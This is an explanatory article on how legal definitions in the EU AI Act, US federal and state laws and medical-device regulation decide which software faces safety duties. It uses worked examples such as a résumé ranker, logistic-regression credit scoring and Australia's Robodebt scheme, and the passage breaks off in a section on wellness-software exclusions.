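# How legal definitions of AI determine which systems escape safety scrutiny

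## How a law decides which systems it covers

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) cover only part of the software that people call AI. Each law defines the systems it covers, and a company whose product falls outside those definitions can sell it without the testing, documentation or outside review that the law requires for other products. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most elaborate of these laws and uses a series of definitions. Several American states have written shorter laws. Regulators of medical devices have been deciding for about forty years which software counts as a device, and most of the tests in today's AI laws have some precedent in their work.

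Safety scrutiny takes several forms. In a conformity assessment, the EU's usual check on products, the maker or an independent body confirms before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. In premarket review, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a medical device before the maker may sell it. An audit is an outside examination of a system or of a company's safety practices, often while the system is in use. Registration lists a system in an official database, so that authorities and buyers at least know it exists. Incident reports are filed after something has gone wrong. California, for example, requires the largest AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, Addicting Info's explainer on state AI laws.

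A law's safety duties apply to a product only after it passes a series of legal tests. The maker, and sometimes later a regulator, must decide whether the product is an AI system (or a medical device), whether the law lists its use, whether an exemption applies, and which class it belongs to. A product can fall outside the duties at any of these steps.

### A résumé-ranking tool under the AI Act

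Suppose a company sells a program that scores résumés against a job description and ranks the applicants by score for a recruiter. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider, the party that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The employer who uses the program is the deployer.

The Act covers the program only if it is an AI system under Article 3(1), which depends on whether it "infers" from its input how to produce its output. A ranker built on a language model qualifies, but one that applies a hand-written formula, such as two points for each year of experience and five for a degree, may not, even if it ranks the same applicants last.

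Article 2 then excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and systems that serve only scientific research, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended Act. A ranker built only for a university's study of hiring bias would therefore fall outside the Act. Publishing the code would not exempt the company, because the Act's exclusion for free and open-source systems does not cover high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban.

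Whether the ranker is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider states in instructions, marketing and technical documents. Annex III of the Act contains an exhaustive list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment and spans eight areas from biometrics to the administration of justice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies an almost identical tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can override it.

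The company could keep the program off the list by selling it to job seekers instead of employers. Job seekers would use it to compare their own résumés with a vacancy and improve the wording. The European Commission would place this product outside the list because the candidate controls the tool and uses it outside the employer's selection process. The same underlying model could power both products. The company might also call the ranker a general text-sorting tool and forbid hiring uses in its terms of service, but the Commission considers that clause insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote hiring uses.

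Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it does not materially influence a decision. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies. The European Commission's examples of exempt hiring software include a program that checks applicants' professional accreditations against official registers, one that schedules interviews, and one that organises résumé information into a database that recruiters can search.

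So the company could remove the score and sell a searchable archive. It is unclear how much it would have to remove, because the same draft classes as high-risk a sourcing tool that searches a recruitment agency's résumé databases by the recruiter's criteria and returns a shortlist, and a page of search results can look a lot like a shortlist.

In its original form, the ranker almost certainly cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption. The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, and scoring applicants on their fitness for a job fits that description closely. Adding a human reviewer would not change this, because the European Commission treats human involvement only as evidence that the software's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before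 sale and register the system. The Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty, but the European Parliament and the Council kept a simplified version, as the law firm Paul Weiss (2026) reported. National authorities can reassess the classification and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

If the company uses none of these ways to avoid the high-risk rules, the ranker needs a conformity assessment. For every Annex III area except biometrics, Article 43 prescribes internal control, which means the provider checks its own system against the requirements, with no outside body involved. The high-risk rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, and a ranker already on the market by then is also exempt until its design changes significantly.

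### Technique, function and the cost of a misplaced line

A technique-based definition covers software based on how its makers built it, and a function-based definition based on what it does or what people use it for. A law on "programs trained by machine learning" is technique-based. A law on "programs that rank job applicants" is function-based, and it would cover a hand-written formula as well as a language model. The AI Act uses both kinds in sequence, first a test for inference and then a list of uses.

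Either kind can go wrong in two directions. A rule is under-inclusive if it misses cases it should cover, and over-inclusive if it covers cases it need not. Most rules are somewhat guilty of both. Imagine a market of 100 systems, 20 of them dangerous, and a choice between two definitions:

| | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | 60 | 15 |
| Dangerous systems covered | 19 | 12 |
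| Dangerous systems missed | 1 | 8 |
| Harmless systems covered | 41 | 3 |

Which definition is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If needlessly scrutinizing one harmless system does 1 unit of harm, and releasing one dangerous system without scrutiny does *k* units, then the broad definition does 41 + *k* units of harm and the narrow one does 3 + 8*k*. The broad definition therefore does less harm whenever *k* exceeds 38/7, or about 5.4. Someone who puts *k* at ten should prefer the broad definition, while someone who puts it at three should prefer the narrow one. Much of the argument over how far AI laws should reach is probably a disagreement about this ratio, though the parties seldom put a number on it.

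When a law applies several tests in sequence, their errors accumulate. If each of three tests wrongly excludes one in ten of the dangerous systems that reach it, the law fails to cover about 27 percent of dangerous systems (1 − 0.9³), even though each test seems accurate on its own.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, narrowed the definition of a "safety component". AI that works as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy, can be high-risk. In the preamble, the legislators wrote that the old definition was unclear and risked extending the high-risk class beyond what a risk-based approach justifies. The new definition excludes software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience. It still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so calling a component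 a "performance optimiser" does not exempt it if a breakdown could injure someone.

### Four things that people call loopholes

People use the word "loophole" for at least four different things, and the evidence that would establish each one is different.

Legislators sometimes leave a system out on purpose. The AI Act's exclusion of military systems is deliberate, and so is its treatment of face recognition that only confirms a traveller's identity against the passport at a border gate. An express exception, a rejected amendment or a recital that gives the reason, found in the text or the legislative record, shows that the choice was deliberate. A company that relies on such an exclusion is not evading the law, though critics may think the exclusion is a bad choice.

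A drafting gap is an omission that nobody chose. To establish one, a critic must show that the law's stated purpose plainly covers the case, that its wording does not, and that there is no sign anyone decided to leave the case out. Annex III avoids one such gap. If its entries on public benefits and policing named only public authorities, an agency could keep the same software outside the high-risk rules by handing the work to a private contractor. The European Commission explains that the drafters added the words "on behalf of" to prevent this. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering still falls outside the law-enforcement entries because it acts on its own behalf. The wording alone does not show whether the drafters intended that exclusion.

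Companies can also avoid a law by redesigning or relabelling a product. The ranker's provider might remove the score, or keep it and rename the program a "résumé organiser". Removing the score may be what legislators wanted, because it removes the risky function, but renaming the program leaves applicants facing the same risk. To tell which had happened, an investigator would need versions of the software and its marketing from before and after the law, internal messages about the reason for the change, and tests of whether the output still sorts people. A short register of high-risk systems would be weak evidence of avoidance, since it would also be short if few such systems existed.

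Finally, a definition can come to cover a smaller share of harmful systems because the technology changed, while the law and companies' intentions stayed the same. Evidence for this has to show that the definition covered most of the harmful systems when legislators wrote it, and that the newer systems fall outside it for reasons unrelated to avoiding the law. The AI Act of 2024 did not explicitly ban software that makes fake intimate images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council added a ban two years later, citing "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of such systems. A critic could reply that the danger was foreseeable in 2024, which would make the omission a drafting gap.

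### The law as of December 2026

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. Article 5 bans some practices outright. A system can be classed as high-risk through Annex III, which lists uses, or through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the product before sale. Article 50 adds disclosure duties for chatbots and AI-generated content. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Other systems face very few duties under the Act.

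These parts take effect at different times. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 and most of the disclosure duties since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. So as of December 2026, no system in the EU is subject to the Act's high-risk duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their makers never change them.

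The guidelines on classification are also unfinished. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even the final version will not bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Sector regulators use their existing powers, as the FDA does with medical devices, and general consumer-protection and civil-rights laws also apply to AI. States have added laws on specific matters, including the largest AI models, election deepfakes and automated decisions about people. Colorado passed the first broad one in 2024, which would have required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination by "high-risk" systems. After delays and a lawsuit, the state replaced it in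 May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences decisions on jobs, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters, as Addicting Info describes. The hypothetical ranker would probably fall under the new law. Its provider would have to give employers documentation, and rejected applicants would get an explanation and a chance to ask for human review, but the law would not require anyone to test the ranker for safety.

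Congress could pre-empt such laws, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but it has not done so. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Later attempts came from the executive branch, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists them: an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states, a White House framework for legislation in March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. Under that statement, federal rules would implicitly pre-empt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. None of these is a statute, and an executive order cannot void a state law by itself.

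The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In June they had circulated a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. State rules for deployers would survive, so the bill's reach depends on how it defines "developer". In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast that change but thinks a federal standard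 is possible.

Medical devices have had settled rules for much longer. In both the US and the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends chiefly on the purpose its maker states for it. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no premarket review, makers of most in the middle class must show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and those in the highest class generally need approval based on their own evidence. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has four classes, and independent bodies assess nearly all devices above the lowest.

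## Definitions by technique: the EU test of inference

Software that does not meet the definition in Article 3(1) escapes every rule in the AI Act on AI systems, including the bans. The definition began in 2021 as a list of programming techniques. Legislators deleted the list during the negotiations, but whether the Act covers a program still depends mostly on how it was built.

### From a list of techniques to one verb

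When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, its draft covered any software that developers had built with a technique from an annex and that could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. (That list was the draft's Annex I. The final Act's Annex I is a different list, of product-safety laws.) The annex had three groups of techniques:

- machine learning, in which software derives patterns from data
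- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that specialists have written down
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (updating a probability as evidence arrives), and search and optimisation methods

Most of the criticism concerned the statistical group. Spreadsheets fit trend lines, survey tools compute margins of error and route planners search for the shortest path, so industry groups and several governments objected that the definition covered nearly all software. Supporters of the draft reasonably answered that the definition only determined which programs went on to the next test. A spreadsheet would have faced almost no requirements unless someone used it for a listed purpose such as ranking job applicants. But a program that the definition excludes never reaches the later tests, however dangerous its use.

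The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, sided with the critics. Their position of December 2022 deleted the annex, dropped the statistical group and defined an AI system as one that "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. In June 2023 the European Parliament also deleted the annex, but its definition named no techniques and did not contain the word "infer". The Parliament's definition stayed close to a 2019 definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries.

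In November 2023, a month before the final deal on the AI Act, the OECD revised that definition and put the verb "infers" at its centre. The EU's negotiators adopted the new wording almost whole. The OECD had written it for a non-binding recommendation, to give governments a shared definition, but in the AI Act the same wording determines whether a product is subject to any duties at all.

### Seven elements

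The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements, six of which exclude very little.

| Element | The Commission's reading | Software it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Anything computational, including quantum and biological computers | None |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human involvement | Fully manual tools |
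| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional | None |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals in the code, or deducible from behaviour | Hardly any |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Derives outputs through AI techniques | Most conventional software |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad categories of output | Little |
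| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Includes data flows and digital spaces | Hardly any |

A system whose user types in every input still has enough autonomy if it generates the output by itself, as a payroll program does. Adaptiveness means learning while in use, and the word "may" makes it optional, so a model that never changes after release can still be an AI system. The Commission acknowledges that other software also makes predictions and recommendations. That leaves inference to distinguish AI systems from other software, and the Commission calls it a "key, indispensable condition".

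In ordinary usage, to infer is to derive a conclusion from premises, and much software does something like that every time it runs. The Commission, however, reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, when a system obtains its model or rules. On this reading, the test is whether the system obtained them through an AI technique.

Whether the résumé ranker from the previous section counts as an AI system can depend on where its weights came from. Suppose a recruiter decides that a year of experience is worth two points and a degree is worth five, and a programmer writes that into code. The program is not an AI system, because a person defined its rules. Suppose instead that an analyst feeds ten years of hiring records into a statistics package, which returns the same weights. The programmer writes the same code, and every applicant gets the same score, but the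 ranker is now much more likely to count as an AI system because its weights come from data. Nobody could tell the two programs apart by running them. An inspector would need the development records, and a company that believes its product is outside the Act has no duty under the Act to keep any.

### How Recital 12 brings technique back

The Act opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles but cannot override the text with them. Recital 12 names two groups of techniques that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Both were among the three groups in the deleted annex.

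The Commission's guidelines restore even more of the 2021 list. Their list of logic- and knowledge-based approaches, from knowledge representation to expert systems, repeats the annex almost word for word and adds "search and optimisation methods", which the annex had grouped with statistical approaches. Only "statistical approaches" and "Bayesian estimation" have no clear successor, and the main dispute was over statistics.

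Recital 12 also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of knowledge-based approaches, because an expert system consists largely of rules that people wrote. In its guidelines, the Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms, but it later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's commentary, found no obvious logic in the examples and concluded that the guidelines had made the recital's contradictions worse.

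Expert systems and payroll programs probably differ only in degree in how they use their rules. An expert system chains its rules together and can reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down. A payroll program applies a few rules in a fixed order, but payroll rules also interact, and a large enough set of them can surprise the people who wrote it.

### What the Commission excludes

Paragraphs 40 to 51 of the guidelines describe four kinds of software outside the definition. The Commission accepts that some of it can infer "in a narrow manner", but considers its capacity to analyse patterns and adjust its output too limited.

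Basic data processing is the least controversial. It covers databases that filter customers by purchase date, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards, and statistical tests on survey data. These programs follow explicit instructions or present data without recommending anything.

Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores each position with a hand-written formula. Although the program has not learned from data, it searches and applies encoded knowledge, both of which the Commission lists among AI techniques a few pages earlier.

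The Commission's examples of mathematical optimisation contain machine learning but still fall outside the definition. A weather model may use a trained component to approximate the physics of clouds, and a satellite operator may use one to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth. The Commission reasons that the learned part speeds up an established calculation and does not change how the system makes decisions. This exclusion depends on what the component does, while the rest of the definition depends on how it was built.

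Simple prediction systems forecast tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, or a share price from its historical mean. Analysts use them mainly as a baseline for judging better models.

Two of the reasons behind these exclusions are odd. One is long use. In the passage on optimisation, the Commission suggests that a system may be shown not to go beyond basic data processing by the fact that it "has been used in consolidated manner for many years". Age has no obvious link to how a system works. Banks were reading cheques with neural networks in the 1990s. Age is also a poor proxy for how well a method is understood, although people who have worked with one for decades usually know how it fails, and supervisors know what to ask about it. Taken at face value, the criterion would eventually exclude every technique, including today's language models, without any of them becoming safer.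 The Commission calls long use only "an indication", which limits the criterion's effect.

The other odd criterion is modest performance. Under paragraph 49, a system falls outside the definition if a "basic statistical learning rule" could achieve its performance, even if it technically relies on machine learning. Read literally, this excludes bad models, though the Commission presumably meant to exclude trivial forecasts. If a benefits agency bought a neural network to predict fraud, and it was no more accurate than assuming the average fraud rate for everyone, a basic rule could match it. The network would then not be an AI system, and people wrongly accused on the basis of its predictions would lose the Act's protection because it was so inaccurate. Simple models can also serve serious purposes. The Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals have used to flag patients at risk, is a regression.

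### One refusal, two models

The largest dispute over the definition concerns logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as a borrower's default. It multiplies each fact about the borrower by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer finds the weights that best fit the record of past loans.

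Take an invented bank whose regression has these weights:

*z* = −1.5 − 0.4 × income + 3.0 × debt ratio + 0.6 × missed payments − 0.1 × years at address

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Ana earns €2,000 a month (income is in thousands, so 2.0) and spends 30 percent of it on debts. She has missed one payment, and she moved house a year ago. Her *z* is −1.5 − 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.9, which gives a default probability of about 29 percent. The bank refuses anyone above 20 percent, so it refuses Ana.

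She then applies to a competitor, which trained a small neural network on similar loans. The network uses the same four facts but passes them through two layers of 16 units each, so it has 369 adjustable numbers, while the regression has five. It estimates her risk at 31 percent, and the competitor also refuses her the loan. Both lenders froze their models before using them.

The neural network is clearly an AI system, because it uses machine learning. It is also high-risk, because Annex III lists the scoring of people's creditworthiness. From December 2027 its provider will therefore have to test it, document it and examine its training data for bias. Whether the bank owes Ana the same protections depends on whether its regression "infers". If a credit officer had picked the same five numbers by hand, the scoring system would almost certainly not meet that test.

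Mathematically, a logistic regression is a neural network with the intermediate layers removed. Its great advantage is that the bank can see how it produced a result. If Ana had lived at her address for ten years, her *z* would have been −1.8 and her risk 14 percent, and she would have got the loan. The weight on address history was enough to cause her rejection, and it would do the same to other people who had recently moved, including many recent immigrants.

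### The dispute over logistic regression

In January 2024, before the Act was final, seven trade bodies for banks, credit bureaus, leasing firms and financial technology companies addressed this problem in a joint statement, the European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring*. They argued that scoring with logistic regression and decision trees follows predetermined rules, does not learn in use and is open to inspection, so it should not be labelled AI when used on its own.

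The trade bodies also proposed a small edit to the recitals. The Parliament's draft warned that simpler techniques such as decision trees could create legal gaps too, "in particular when" developers combined them with machine learning. The trade bodies added regression to the list and changed "in particular" to "only". Under that wording, regression used alone would no longer have been a concern of the Act. Legislators adopted neither version, and the final Recital 12 does not mention regression.

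The question therefore passed to the Commission. On 5 February 2025, the MLex news article *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the guidelines were late because Commission departments disagreed over whether the law should cover logistic regression. The Commission published them the next day. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, "as requested by the financial sectors, most notably banks".

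Paragraph 42 is oddly worded. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Grammatically, regression is an example of the established methods, not of the excluded systems. The banks read the sentence as excluding regression itself. The explanation that follows gives their reading some support, since it says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

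On 7 February, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, responded with *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), which argued that paragraph 42 concerns regression only as an aid to optimisation. Paragraph 45 justifies the exclusion by distinguishing changes that make a system run better from "adjustments of their decision making models". A regression used to decide who gets a benefit is a decision-making model, so the group reads it as staying in scope. The ICCL added that under Recital 12 a system goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and that any one of the three is enough. It also called the long-use criterion "bizarre".

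The wording favours the ICCL, though the reported history of the text favours the banks. 

The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025. Like its guidelines on classification, they bind nobody.

### The industry's case and the replies

By spring 2026 the financial industry feared that its gains would be reversed. On 23 April, associations representing about 2,500 German banks and insurers warned of "indications" that the EU's AI Office might extend the definition to common statistical methods, in the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026). They did not describe the indications, beyond mentioning that some national supervisors had found the definition hard to interpret. They argued that companies had planned investment and compliance around the February 2025 text and that a reversal would upset those plans.

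Their main argument is that people can read these models. The German Association of Actuaries, or DAV (2026), illustrated this with an invented generalised linear model of car-insurance claims. Generalised linear models include linear and logistic regression. The weight on the driver's age is −0.025, so each additional year multiplies the expected number of claims by e^(−0.025), a fall of about 2.5 percent. An actuary can check whether that fall is plausible. In a neural network trained on the same data, the predicted claims rose and fell irregularly with age, and no single number accounted for the pattern.

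The industry also points out that supervisors already examine these models. Banks validate them independently, test them against past outcomes and keep records that an auditor can follow, so the AI Act would duplicate existing work. The DAV adds that if a transparent model carries the same burden as an opaque one, insurers have less reason to stay with the transparent model.

This argument is weaker as a reading of Article 3(1) than as policy. The DAV treats the lack of self-adaptation as a reason its models are not AI, but adaptiveness is optional under the definition, and the neural network that refused Ana does not adapt either. The DAV also argues that experts specify the whole equation in advance, yet it describes each update as "a new statistical estimation" from selected data, and deriving a model from data is what the Commission means by inference. Opacity is not part of the definition.

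The duplication argument also has a problem, which the European Central Bank (ECB) identified even though it supports the industry on regression. The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) notes that banking supervisors have a different mandate from the authorities that enforce the AI Act and generally "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of it. A banking supervisor checks whether a model predicts losses well enough to keep the bank solvent, and a model can pass that check while treating some applicants unfairly.

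There is some evidence that this happens. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. One measure was the disparate-impact ratio, which divides the rate of favourable outcomes in a disadvantaged group by the rate among everyone else. A ratio of 1 means parity, and US employment regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The logistic regression scored 0.67, although it used no sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. The neural network was more accurate but had a lower ratio, 0.58.

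The industry is right that the simpler model did less harm, and a rule that pushed lenders towards neural networks could increase the harm. But the regression was still unfair, even though it was easy to read. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and reduced accuracy only slightly, and a lender is more likely to find such a correction if someone requires it to look for one.

The ECB proposed a narrower exemption than the German banks did. It would exclude generalised linear models used for credit scoring from the high-risk category, unless they form part of a more complex system. In April the European insurance authority, EIOPA, made a similar request for insurers, which the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE 2026) endorsed. The difference between the ECB's exemption and the banks' matters because the Act's bans also apply only to AI systems. The bans would still cover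 regression under the ECB's proposal, but if the definition excluded regression, an authority could use it for social scoring that the Act would otherwise prohibit.

Neither request has clearly succeeded. In its draft classification guidelines of May 2026, the Commission repeats that a system must first be an AI system and refers readers to the earlier guidelines for what that means. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged. Two days after the regulation was adopted, EIOPA put the request to the Commission again in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, calls the unchanged definition "a major source of uncertainty".

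There is no well-documented case of a lender replacing a neural network with a regression to escape the Act. With the high-risk duties a year away, few would have had a reason to. The record shows that the industry kept its existing models and lobbied over the definition. If the exclusion holds, lenders may redesign their models to qualify for it, but the new models would not necessarily be simpler. A regression with thousands of engineered variables is still a regression, but nobody can interpret it as an actuary can interpret one with five weights. The German banks partly concede this, accepting that a regression can belong to an AI system when other components choose its variables or keep retraining it.

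### Robodebt and the harm from fixed rules

Some of the worst harm from automated decisions has involved no inference. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on it. The tax office held totals for longer periods, often a year. When the figures disagreed and the recipient did not supply payslips or other proof, the program spread the total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

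An example with invented numbers shows the error. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The program spreads her A$26,000 income evenly over the year, which puts her earnings at A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the program calculates that the government overpaid her by A$450 in each fortnight she was out of work. It bills her for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

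The government had to stop relying on averaging in late 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. The commission also heard from families who linked relatives' suicides to the debts.

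The use would be high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. But officials wrote the averaging rule, and the program only divided and subtracted. That is basic data processing, and the Commission gives software that calculates an average as one example. An EU agency that ran the same scheme would therefore have none of the Act's high-risk duties. Those duties would probably apply if the agency used a trained model to estimate the fortnightly incomes, even if the estimates were better.

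There is a case for this result. In the Digital Omnibus, legislators described the high-risk requirements as addressing "specific risks inherent to AI systems", such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and lack of transparency. Australia's problem was that the government ignored its own welfare law, and a court could deal with that under the same law. A definition wide enough for Robodebt would also cover parking fines and income-tax calculators. But Robodebt's victims faced both poor accuracy and a lack of transparency, and the courts took about four years to stop it. Testing the formula on a few hundred people with known payslips would have exposed the error before any letters went out.

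Code written by language models makes it harder to tell which systems the definition covers. If an official asks a model to write the averaging program and accepts what it produces, natural persons have arguably not "solely" defined the rules, so the exclusion in Recital 12 might not apply. Yet the finished program would do the same arithmetic as one a civil servant wrote.

### The definition in US federal law

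Congress defined AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. § 9401). The definition starts from the OECD's 2019 wording, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. It then adds three steps, in which the system perceives an environment, turns those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and uses "model inference" to formulate options.

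A fitted logistic regression probably meets this definition, since a computer derives the model from data and Congress made no exception for old or weak methods. Robodebt probably does not, because officials supplied the model. So the American definition draws nearly the same line as the ICCL does in Europe.

This definition has far fewer legal consequences, however. The 2020 law mainly organises federal research, and although presidents have borrowed its definition for executive orders, the law does not by itself impose safety duties on private companies. American banks have had little reason to contest the definition, because their lending falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits discrimination and requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. That act applies whether the lender used a neural network, a regression or a loan officer's judgment, so Ana would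 be entitled to an explanation from both lenders.

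## Definitions by intended purpose, and products that disclaim it

American lending law covers a loan refusal however the lender reached it, and medical device law treats software similarly. A product is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, whether it contains a neural network, a table of doses or no electronics at all. This function-based definition has lasted through decades of new technology, but its weakness is that the maker states the intended purpose.

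### How regulators establish a purpose

US law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or functions of the body. Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA looks for the maker's "objective intent", which it can infer from the maker's statements, the product's design and how the maker distributes it, rather than the maker's private thoughts. Suppose a company sells an app as a "skin diary", but the app photographs moles and displays the probability that each one is a melanoma. The FDA could call the app a diagnostic device because of its design, whatever the company wrote in the app store.

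The FDA can also consider whether the maker knows that customers use the product for an unadvertised purpose. Under the regulation since 2021, however, a company's knowledge that doctors use an authorised device in a new way is not enough by itself to show that the company intends that use.

EU law relies more on the manufacturer's own words. The 1993 directive on medical devices defined intended purpose as the use the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions or in promotional material. The 2017 regulation that replaced it has a very similar definition.

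In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled for the first time on how the definition of a medical device applies to stand-alone software, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2018) noted. The Snitem case began with a French decree that required special certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association for device companies, and Philips France, which sold such software, asked France's highest administrative court to annul the decree. They argued that some of this software was already a medical device with a CE marking, the label that shows conformity with EU rules, and that France could not demand a second check. They wanted the software to count as a medical device because that status let companies sell it across the EU without national certification.

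The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) held that software has a specifically medical purpose if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and warns of contraindications, interactions or excessive doses. Such software is a medical device even though it never acts on the patient's body. Software that only stores records, names the generic version of a drug or repeats the contraindications in the drug maker's leaflet is not a device, because it doesn't produce new information about a particular patient.

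The judges looked at the software's purpose and disregarded how it produces its effect, so a change of technique does not change whether it is a device. A checker built from hand-written rules in 2014 and a language model sold for the same job today are both devices. A calculator that multiplies a child's weight by a fixed dose per kilogram would probably be one too, although, like Robodebt's averaging, it would fail the AI Act's test of inference. The FDA similarly disregards the hardware platform. Its *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) explains that the agency replaced "mobile application" with "software function" in its guidance because the definition applies to a function wherever it runs.

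But the CJEU also held that use in a medical setting does not make software a device. The manufacturer must have intended it for a specifically medical purpose. The court took this rule from its 2012 ruling in Brain Products, where it found that a system for recording brain activity was not a medical device because its maker did not sell it for medical use. A maker can therefore change a product's legal status without changing the product.

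### What counts as a wellness claim

The US Congress made that choice of words more valuable in 2016, when it removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to the diagnosis or treatment of disease. The exclusion does not cover hardware. For low-risk wellness hardware, and for software that links a healthy lifestyle to a disease, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, meaning it announces that it will not enforce rules that may legally apply.

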